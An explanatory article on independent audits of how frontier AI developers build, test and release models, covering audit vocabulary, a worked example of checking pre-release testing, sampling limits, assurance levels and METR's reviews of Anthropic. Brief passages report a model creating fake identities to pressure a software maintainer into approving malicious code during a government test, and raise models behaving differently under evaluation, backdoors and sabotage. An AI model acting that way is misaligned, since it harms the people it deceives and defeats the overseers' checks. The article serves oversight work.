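# Independent audits of how AI developers build their systems

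## What it means to audit how an AI system was developed

An audit of AI development examines everything a developer does to make and release a model: data, training, testing, security, internal use and the decisions to go ahead. It is distinct from a test of the finished system. An auditor from outside the company looks at records and computer systems that the public cannot see, talks to staff, compares the findings with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Some laws and proposals would require developers to let an independent auditor do this.

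The debate mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anyone with an account can try their products, but few people outside the companies can find out which tests the staff ran on a model, what went wrong in them, or why managers thought it ready for release. Process audits exist to examine what outsiders cannot learn by querying the model. In *AI Certification*, a review of certification schemes, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) use the term "Potemkin attributes" for features that no outsider can detect from the product alone, such as how thoroughly it was tested before release. Bias is different, because an organised group can detect it by querying a model often enough, although a single user probably cannot.

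In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a detailed proposal for audits of frontier developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that AI systems currently get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Several of these researchers work at organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have some stake in the field's growth. Their definitions are nonetheless the most careful available for AI.

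### The stages of development

Work on a large model starts with data. The developer collects text, code and images from the web and licensed sources, removes duplicates and unwanted material, and decides the proportions of different kinds of data. An auditor could trace a sample back to its source, or check that a filter the company describes publicly, such as one that removes instructions for growing pathogens, really ran on the training data. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, gives some idea of which records to request. Its data controls, in the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted unchanged as *Information Technology*, cover how the organisation acquired and chose its data, where the data came from, the required quality and how staff prepared the data.

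During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training text well. Further training with worked examples and feedback shapes how it answers and what it refuses. An auditor examining this stage works mostly from computer logs, and can use them to compare the computing power a company reports with the power it used. Brundage and colleagues give a training-compute figure as their example of something an outsider might verify. Access logs are relevant to security because a thief who copies the weights has the model.

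Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. Staff measure what the model can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and whether its safeguards work. An auditor asks whether the company set its danger threshold before seeing the results, whether it tested the same version it released, and whether its published account left out a bad result. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders working from public information can seldom tell whether a result was left out.

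To audit the decision to release a model, an auditor can compare the minutes of the meeting at which managers approved the release with the developer's safety framework. Many frontier developers have published such a framework, which sets out the dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. If managers pressed a safety team to narrow its work or sign off early, there may be no written record of it, so the auditor will also need interviews. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a channel for staff to report concerns, and an auditor could ask whether anyone has used it and what happened next.

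Developers also use their models internally, often before release and occasionally without planning to release them. Testing the public product does not cover this use. An auditor could ask which teams and systems ran the model, with what permissions, and whether anyone kept logs.

A model and the software around it keep changing after release, so an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An auditor would examine the company's rule for which changes trigger new tests and check whether staff followed it.

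Before anyone can audit a developer, the developer has to keep an audit trail, as Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*. They expected developers to record at least the origin of all training data and the outcome of every risk assessment before deployment. At the time, no logging standards covered the whole range of AI applications. If a company never wrote down why it dropped a test, an auditor a year later will struggle to reconstruct the reason.

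### Audit, verification, evaluation, certification, accreditation

Most of the vocabulary comes from conformity assessment, the older practice of checking products and factories against standards. An audit is a systematic check of evidence against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official international vocabulary, adds that someone must define the requirements before the audit begins. These audit criteria may come from a law, a standard or a promise the company has made. Without them, an expert's month-long examination of a company is not an audit, even if the expert has full access and learns a great deal.

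Verification is narrower and means checking whether a particular claim is true. ISO/IEC reserve the word for events that have already occurred and results already obtained, and use "validation" for claims about a future use. For example, an auditor can verify that a company ran its biology tests on the final version of a model, but can only judge how plausible the evidence makes the claim that the model will never help a terrorist.

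Evaluation means testing or analysing a model or practice to learn what it is like, with or without a pass mark. If a model answers 70% of a set of difficult chemistry questions correctly, that score is an evaluation result. It becomes evidence in an audit when somebody compares it with the level at which the company had promised to add safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose frontier audits in which auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security and also evaluate its systems and practices against the relevant standards. Both tasks require access to information that the company does not publish.

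*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer written for the US standards agency NIST, treats testing, inspection and auditing as ways of gathering evidence, none of which includes a formal statement that the product meets the standard. Such a statement is called certification when an independent body makes it and a declaration when the supplier does. According to the primer, a declaration is generally enough where a fault would have minor consequences, where the law punishes offenders suitably, or where bad goods can be removed from the market.

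Accreditation is official recognition that an auditing or certifying body is itself competent and impartial. No higher body accredits the accreditors, so they declare their own conformity with the standard for accreditors, sometimes with a review by their peers in other countries.

An audit gives its user assurance, or justified confidence in a claim. Assurance comes in degrees, which Brundage and colleagues propose expressing on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, but it is never a guarantee. The testing company UL objected to a draft of the NIST primer on this ground, arguing that conformity assessment gives people an incentive to meet requirements but cannot ensure that they always do.

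### First, second and third parties

In a first-party check, a developer examines itself. In a second-party check, somebody who wants to use the product examines the developer, as when a bank examines an AI supplier before signing a contract. In a third-party check, the examiner is neither the developer nor its customer and has no stake in the result.

ISO/IEC define the first party, here the AI developer, more broadly than most readers would expect. The definition includes investors and promoters, as well as outside consultants who act for the company and under its control. An auditing firm that owns shares in an AI developer would therefore not count as a third party. In standards language, an internal audit is still an audit, so anyone who reads that a company has "audited" its safety work needs to ask who did it.

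### Product, process and organisation

Auditors can investigate the same danger in three different ways. Suppose the concern is that a model might help somebody make a biological weapon. To check the product, auditors question the model and record its answers. To check the process, they examine how the company made this particular model, including what it filtered out of the data, which biology tests it ran and when, and who saw the scores before launch. To check the organisation, they examine the standing arrangements that will also apply to the next model, such as whether the safety team has the staff and authority to stop a release, and how well the company guards its model weights.

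Assessments of a model, the process used to develop it, and the company's usual procedures can reach different conclusions. A model developed carelessly may pass its product test by luck, and careful development doesn't guarantee a sound model. A company with good procedures may also skip them for one rushed release.

In their 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues favour auditing the organisation. They argue that risk arises from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer, so even a rigorous test of one component leads to wrong conclusions about the whole. This argument is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown empirically that audits of AI organisations prevent harm. The nearest evidence comes from older industries. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which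 found that certified companies were more likely to have real environmental practices in place and that companies with those practices performed better. These findings are correlations, and a factory's emissions are much easier to measure than a model's safety.

### Early proposals, 2018 to 2021

The idea of auditing AI developers as well as their products goes back at least to May 2018, when Australia's Chief Scientist, Alan Finkel, proposed a "Turing Certificate" in a speech in Sydney. In *What would it take for you to put the same level of trust …*, Finkel (2018) proposed that independent auditors certify both companies and products, checking business processes and continuing compliance. He argued that buyers need to be able to trust the maker of an app because the app may be radically different in five weeks, whereas a washing machine will be the same machine in five years. Finkel had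 run a company that made devices for insertion into human brains, and had come to believe that quality standards helped build the business. The scheme would be voluntary, with government purchasing as the incentive to join. Cihon and colleagues recorded that nobody had enacted it by 2021. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), a group of 59 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, asked how outsiders could tell whether developers kept to the ethics principles that dozens of them had published. They proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them, and that third-party auditors with secure access to private information check those claims. To put such audits into practice, they recommended only a task force on how to conduct and pay for them, since no established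 techniques existed. These two early documents explain where the vocabulary came from, but neither describes a scheme in operation.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an outside group gets access to a model a few weeks before launch and tests whether it can carry out a cyberattack. This is an evaluation of the product, though newspapers may well call it an audit. The testers learn what the model could do at that time and under their conditions, but not how the developer trained it or whether anybody would have delayed the launch if the result had been worse. A process auditor would still want to read their report, because its date shows whether managers could have seen it before deciding whether to launch, and because a large gap between the testers' scores and the company's own would cast doubt on the company's testing.

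It can be unclear whether a government institute that tests AI models is a third party. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then dealt with. ISO/IEC list regulators that protect consumers among the second parties because they represent users. UL held that government usually acts as a second party and sometimes as a third. Under the definition used for AI audits, a public institute that neither built the model nor plans to buy it can reasonably count as a third party. Its tests are still evaluations of a product, but it would be auditing the process if it checked a developer's training and testing records against a legal duty.

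The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the case most likely to mislead, because it does follow an audit by an outside auditor. In 2021, Cihon and colleagues looked at seven AI certification programmes and proposals and found none for process management. ISO and IEC published the standard, formally titled *Information technology*, in December 2023. CEN, the European standards committee, approved it without changes as a European standard on 13 March 2026. Adoption is voluntary. CEPA, a think tank, reports that Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates, and Anthropic makes its own available on a public web page.

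The certificate covers a management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation handles AI. The organisation decides what falls within that system and which risks are acceptable, and its own management approves whatever risk remains. The standard's annex lists controls for data, testing, deployment, monitoring and much else. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, an organisation need not use them all, but it must justify each omission in a document called the statement of applicability. Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate while accepting very different levels of risk. The scope can also be narrow. The certificate that Microsoft announced, issued by an accredited certifier called Mastermind, covers two named offerings, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot.

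The certificate therefore comes from a third-party audit of an organisation, or of the parts it chose to submit, and the audit covers the development process only in part. Certifiers of management systems check that a company has written procedures and follows them, which includes examining some files. A customer can infer that the company has a procedure for recording where its data come from, but would need a separate check to find out whether the data for a particular model came from where the company claims.

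Finally, a developer may write a report on the safety of its new model and pay an outside firm to review it. Payment alone does not settle whether the review is independent, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. ISO/IEC's criterion is control. If the developer chooses the questions, can edit the text and can withhold an unwelcome review, the reviewer is working as part of the first party. This is a current concern because developers usually grant access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues find that the companies have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of such work. A reviewer who reads only the report can judge whether its reasoning is coherent, while one who traces its statements back to the test logs is verifying claims. The review would be a third-party audit of the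 development process only if the reviewer were free of the developer's control, measured the underlying work against criteria fixed beforehand, such as the company's own safety framework, and reported the conclusion even if the company disliked it.

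## How an audit of the development process is carried out

An audit of an AI developer follows much the same order as an audit of company accounts. The auditor and the company first agree on the criteria, scope and access. The auditor then gathers evidence, assesses it and reports, and later checks whether the company has corrected any problems. For AI developers, this procedure exists mostly in proposals. The most detailed are the one by Brundage and colleagues and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a guide to checking whether companies follow their own safety frameworks.

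The example throughout this section is a developer that states it ran its dangerous-capability tests on the final version of a model before releasing it. These tests measure whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

### Fixing the criteria and scope

The auditor first has to define the claim precisely enough to check it against evidence. "Dangerous-capability tests" might mean every test in the developer's safety framework or only those that staff thought relevant to this model. "Before release" might mean before the public launch or before the developer's own engineers began using the model, which may have been weeks earlier. "Final version" is the hardest term to define, because the product's behaviour depends not only on the model's weights but also on the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places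 ahead of every conversation), the filters for questions and answers, and the tools the model can operate. Brundage and colleagues warn that adding a tool or relaxing a filter can materially change how easily people can misuse a system, even if the weights stay the same.

Suppose the two sides agree on this reading. Staff must have completed every test listed in the safety framework, using the weights that customers later received, before managers approved the public launch. A significant change to filters or tools, as the framework defines "significant", requires a new test.

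Real frameworks are often vaguer. Homewood and colleagues cite OpenAI's first one, from 2023, in which the company described its risk thresholds as "speculative". An auditor can grade such commitments as they are written. This is inexpensive and easy for outsiders to follow, but it leaves a great deal to interpretation. A more exact method, common in finance, is to break each commitment into controls, which are specific measures that someone can check are in place. In the example above, one control might be that the testing software records which version of the model it loaded, and another that the release software blocks any version without a completed test record. The company, or a firm it hires, draws up the controls beforehand, and the auditor tests a random selection of them.

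A company that writes its own controls can write controls that are easy to meet. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and standards of success instead of confirming those the company chose.

The scope defines which models and risks the audit covers. Brundage and colleagues propose four groups of risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft or tampering, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Developers run many models at once, including versions for particular customers and internal research models with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly find that the flagship model is in good order but miss a riskier one. If the auditor checks the example claim for only one model, the auditor has to state that clearly in the report.

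A developer may hire an auditor before the audit criteria are ready. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have each agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Their minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

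### Agreeing access

Researchers sort access to the model itself into three grades. With black-box access, an auditor sends the model questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and may let the auditor fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). White-box access gives the auditor the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it produces an answer) and the gradients (which show how small changes in the weights would alter the result). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers the material around the model: code, documentation, training data and the findings of the company's own tests.

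Black-box access varies in how much it gives an auditor. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes in it a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also includes the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. Both help an auditor tell whether a model was unable to answer a dangerous question or declined to.

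One argument against relying on outputs alone is technical. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on how skilfully the auditor chooses them. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour. According to Casper and colleagues, white-box access lets auditors mount stronger attacks on the model and interpret its workings more thoroughly. A model's answers also can't show when the company ran its biology test or which version it tested.

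*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. It argues that querying a system produces concrete evidence about that particular system, and that the results are faithful to how it would behave in practice. This is a good reason not to let an auditor work from documents alone, but the results are faithful only if the auditor queries the configuration that customers use and the model behaves the same way when it is being tested. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, raised doubts about the second condition when Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, showed low deception rates.

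Much of a process audit depends more on documents and staff than on the model. Homewood and colleagues rate organisation charts and descriptions of procedures as low in confidentiality, board minutes, approval emails and staff interviews as medium, and system logs, test results and messages between teams about safety problems as high. Most of the evidence that would settle the example claim is in the high group. A review limited to charts, minutes and published reports would cost little and carry little security risk, but it could establish only that the company had a rule about testing the final version.

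Companies sometimes offer a statement in place of the record, and an auditor can cite the statement but cannot check it. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR, another evaluation organisation, tested an OpenAI model, it received an attestation that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

The most demanding request for access so far is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Its signatories ask frontier developers to give outside evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, except to customer data. This would include the tools and rooms that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments, and candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. The letter is not binding, and several signatories run organisations that would do this work.

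Auditors' access also depends on how much time they have. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, whereas external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. With more time, auditors can design new tests and repeat failed ones. But a longer period also creates a problem for the example claim, because the developer may keep changing the model during those four weeks and release something different from what the outsiders tested.

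### Protecting secrets during the work

Fear of leaks is one of the main objections to audits. Auditors in other fields have long worked under restrictions meant to reduce this risk. A developer can issue the auditor a monitored laptop or provide a reading room on its premises. It can limit the auditor's account to the files needed for the audit, set the account to expire automatically and log every file the auditor opens. Brundage and colleagues also point to the "clean teams" used in company mergers, whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. A developer can also divide the most sensitive material among several auditors.

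The auditor can study a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers, by sending instructions through a software interface and receiving only the results. The results can still reveal information about the model, and Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that outsiders can infer details of its architecture from the probabilities it returns. More ambitious methods use secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a chip where neither side can see the other's data. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, OpenMined's PySyft, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

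The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret. If the developer sees them, it can train the next model on them, and later scores will mean little. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to agree not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting marker text in the questions so the auditor can check whether a model has been trained on them.

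### Gathering evidence for the example claim

Suppose the developer ran its biology and cyber tests from 3 to 6 March, managers approved the launch on 12 March, and the model went public on 16 March. The auditor would still need to find out whether anybody changed the model after 6 March.

The auditor starts with the version records. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint file has a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents that changes if even one number in the file changes. The auditor calculates the hash of the weights that customers are using and compares it with the hash in the test record. If the two match, the staff tested the released weights. In this case they differ, because the tests used a checkpoint saved on 2 March and the public model comes from one saved on 9 March, after engineers had fine-tuned the model again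 to stop it refusing harmless questions.

That is strong but not yet conclusive evidence against the claim. Engineers often store weights at lower precision to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the hash without any further training. Staff may also have tested the 9 March checkpoint and filed the results elsewhere. The auditor therefore asks for records of any changes made between the two files, and for the results of any other tests from that week.

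If the developer will not let the auditor handle the weights, the auditor can use a weaker method and compare statistical patterns in the answers of the tested and public models. Brundage and colleagues include this technique in their proposal but say that researchers need to establish its limits more rigorously.

Time stamps show the order of events, but somebody with the right permissions can alter them. An auditor would therefore compare records kept by different teams. The test log should agree with the schedule that assigned chips to the job, and with the emails or tickets in which people asked for approval. Altering all of these consistently is harder than altering one, because it takes planning and probably several people. The order of events can also show that managers approved a launch without seeing all the test results, for example if they approved it on 12 March and the last scores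 arrived on the 13th.

The auditor then uses the test logs to check that the developer ran every test in the framework and that each one finished. A biology test with 200 questions may have crashed after 140. Staff may also have run it three times and reported only the lowest score. The auditor also checks the test settings, because results reported only with the filters on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if users got around the filters.

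Then the auditor repeats a test. Say the developer recorded 60% on the 200 biology questions. With that many questions, chance typically moves the score by up to 3.5 percentage points in either direction, so a repeat score of 58% would be consistent with the record. The auditor runs the test on both checkpoints and gets 61% from the one saved on 2 March and 75% from the public model. The recorded score evidently came from the earlier version, and the extra fine-tuning made the model more willing to answer dangerous questions. However, even an exact match in May would not prove that anybody ran the test in March.

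Interviews help the auditor find out where to look. The head of safety can explain the rule that a model must be tested again after fine-tuning, but the engineer who did the fine-tuning knows what happened and may never have heard of the rule. Homewood and colleagues recommend walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a piece of work from start to finish and notes who does each step. They also warn that staff may hold back. Employees may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, stand to gain financially from a launch, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Private interviews help, as does a clear statement from management about what employees are free to disclose.

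The auditor could reasonably have accepted the claim if the hashes had matched, the logs had been complete, the time records had agreed and the repeat score had been consistent. The remaining doubt would have been whether several people had fabricated the records together.

### What a sample can miss

An auditor cannot read everything. Suppose the developer logged 10,000 test runs over the past year and requires every log to identify the exact version of the model tested. The auditor draws 60 logs at random.

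If 5% of the logs break the rule, the chance that 60 randomly chosen logs all comply is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so the sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one breach. If only 1% of the logs break the rule, that chance falls to 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%, and the auditor will more likely than not see nothing wrong. The auditor would have to read 299 logs to have a 95% chance of seeing a breach.

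A clean sample gives only limited assurance. If an auditor checks 60 randomly chosen logs and all are in order, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of all the logs break the rule. Among 10,000 logs, nearly 500 could still break it. A random sample of 60 also has only a 0.6% chance of including a particular run the public cares about, such as the last biology test before a major launch.

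The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach and has a complete list of logs. If an inexperienced auditor spots only half of the breaches in the sample, the 95% in the first case falls to about 78%. No sample, however large, will include a log that somebody removed before the auditor arrived. One remedy is to compare the logs with records of how much computing power the company used, because a hidden run still uses chips.

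Random sampling suits large numbers of routine records. Decisions to release a major model are few enough that an auditor can examine every one. For other records, it makes sense to sample more heavily from periods when staff had the most reason to cut corners, such as the week before a launch.

### Judging the evidence

The auditor then compares the findings with the criteria. In the example, the claim is false because staff tested the 2 March checkpoint and customers received the one from 9 March. If the safety framework requires extra safeguards only when a model scores 80% on the biology test, a proper test would have led to the same decision, since the public model scored 75%. The developer still broke its rule, and the consequences were small only by luck. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a review of compliance, which checks whether the company followed its framework, from a review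 of adequacy, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. A review of adequacy would cover whether 80% is a sensible threshold.

The cause of the breach affects how likely it is to recur. If one engineer bypassed a working control, the fault may be isolated, but if the release software accepts versions without a test record, the breach will probably happen again. An auditor might miss this flaw in a random sample of logs but could find it by watching somebody prepare a release for ten minutes.

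If a commitment is too vague or records are missing, the auditor can report that there is too little information to determine compliance. A refusal to provide records is more serious. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company denies access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already provide. For example, a developer that withheld its version records without adequate justification would not get the benefit of the doubt.

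Before finalising its conclusion, the auditor should give the company a chance to correct factual errors. For example, the company might produce a misfiled test of the 9 March checkpoint that would change the finding. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document such responses so that readers can see what the company disputed and how the auditor dealt with it. A chance to correct facts could turn into a negotiation over the verdict, which is harder for the auditor to resist when it hopes to be hired again.

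### Reporting and following up

Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit report set out the scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, along with recommendations for fixing faults. The report would also list what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. The full text would go to the board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

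Homewood and colleagues describe several options for what a company discloses about a review, from saying nothing, to announcing only that the review took place, to publishing a detailed report with planned corrections. Silence may make staff more open with the reviewer, but it gives outsiders no assurance. Signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want evaluators to be able to publish their findings and evidence. Under their proposal, the company could ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect certain interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

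METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a 2026 pilot that followed part of this sequence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR first prepared private reports, then published its own account with a statement about redactions.

After an audit finds a breach, the first decision is whether the developer must pause anything. Homewood and colleagues list three possible responses: carry on as before, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. They associate the first response with a minimal review and the second with more thorough reviews. In the example, the model is already public, so it is too late to delay its release. The developer can run the missing tests on the current version and change its release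 software to block any model whose hash does not match a completed test record. At the next launch, the auditor tries to release an untested version to check whether the software blocks it.

How often auditors should return depends on how quickly what they are auditing changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occur, and using automated monitoring for settings that change daily. Homewood and colleagues recommend a review every 12 months for all but the most minimal approach. A yearly audit on its own could find a breach up to a year late.

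### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit like this could take three weeks or years, and readers of the report need to know which. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell them. The level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, so a company could receive a high-assurance finding that its safety practices are poor. Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

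| Level | Duration and cost | Typical access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company states about its own practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; release and incident records; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
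| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware itself; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to evade the checks or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

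An AAL-1 audit covers one system and reveals little about the rest of the company. It can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests detect, and obvious inconsistencies between a company's policies and its documents. To check the example claim, the auditor would probably have little more than a signed statement that staff had tested the final version, which a careless developer could make in good faith even if it were false.

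At AAL-2 the auditor looks at company practices as well as one or more systems, and relies mainly on direct evidence. The work includes repeating a sample of the company's own tests and confirming that the audited model is the one in use. This is the lowest level at which an auditor could properly settle the example claim. Brundage and colleagues offer several model conclusions for AAL-2, including that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". Such an audit should catch negligence and selective reporting of good results, but would probably miss a long-running effort to conceal something or a training run kept off the company's records.

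AAL-3 covers all of a company's activities. Auditors would follow major training runs and releases as they happened, and would learn before the launch about the fine-tuning on 9 March. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Its auditors would look for forged logs and hidden training runs, using methods that come partly from verifying arms control treaties. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 may eventually be needed to check an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

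For now, they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The latter group might include, for example, only companies that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the world's best. They do not say who should undergo the two higher levels, and they describe all four levels as preliminary sketches that later policy analysis should specify more rigorously.

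Only AAL-1 was achievable when the scale was published in January 2026. The paper that introduced it projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting intellectual property and standardising methods. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates depended on significant investment starting soon.

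## What outside reviewers of AI companies have done so far

Outsiders have tested AI models before release for several years, and since 2025 they have also begun to examine how companies assess and control the risks of those models. The companies took part in the reviews below voluntarily, and none of the reviews was a full audit of how a company develops its models.

Most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, as Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026. Much of the published work that goes further comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, funded by donations. METR accepts access and free tokens (credit for running their models) from the companies it assesses, but no payment. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, but most of its published reviews concern Anthropic. The published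 record therefore covers METR's work and Anthropic much better than the industry as a whole.

### Testing a model before release

METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In such tests, outsiders run their own tasks on a model and measure what it can do. METR regularly measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need.

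Testers may have as little as a week, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a product test can still reveal behaviour that no document would have. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to an Anthropic statement summarised beneath Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute reported no evidence of real-world harm. A process auditor would then ask whether Anthropic's staff had seen similar behaviour in their own tests and what they did about it.

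### Reviewing a company's risk report

A risk report is a developer's written argument that the danger from its models is acceptably low. The reviewer examines the argument and its evidence, and may never run the model. METR published its first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025, after Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. Sabotage here means autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's staff had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and thought their methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

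The best-documented case is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examines a February 2026 report by Anthropic. The company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low, because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to settle the question and relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

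The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement. It contained the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and its final text on 27 April.

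The survey was weak evidence. Its most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic then contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

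METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the public report. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard in the follow-up conversations, but it saw only summaries and could not check the messages.

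METR also found a gap in the argument. A model might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. This would not be full automation, but it could still speed up AI development enormously and so create the danger Anthropic was trying to rule out.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. It based its own judgment on its tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. If it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Reviewers who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed that Anthropic's evidence for it was poor.

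Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review or veto its publication, but it did neither. METR was free to disclose any redactions. METR expected Anthropic to make small changes to its report, correcting its account of the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR (2026) published reviews of both the original report and the version it anticipated, and recommended that readers use the first. This was sensible, because a company that corrects its report before the review appears can make the criticism look mistaken. The larger faults, including the survey's crude answer options, remained in both versions.

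METR had followed a similar procedure two months earlier with Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It reviewed the 11 February version and a revised version it received on 3 March (METR, 2026).

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For its next large project, METR went beyond a company document and had a team work inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team tried to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over that period, or roughly half a year of work for one person. According to Bot Mutiny, the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

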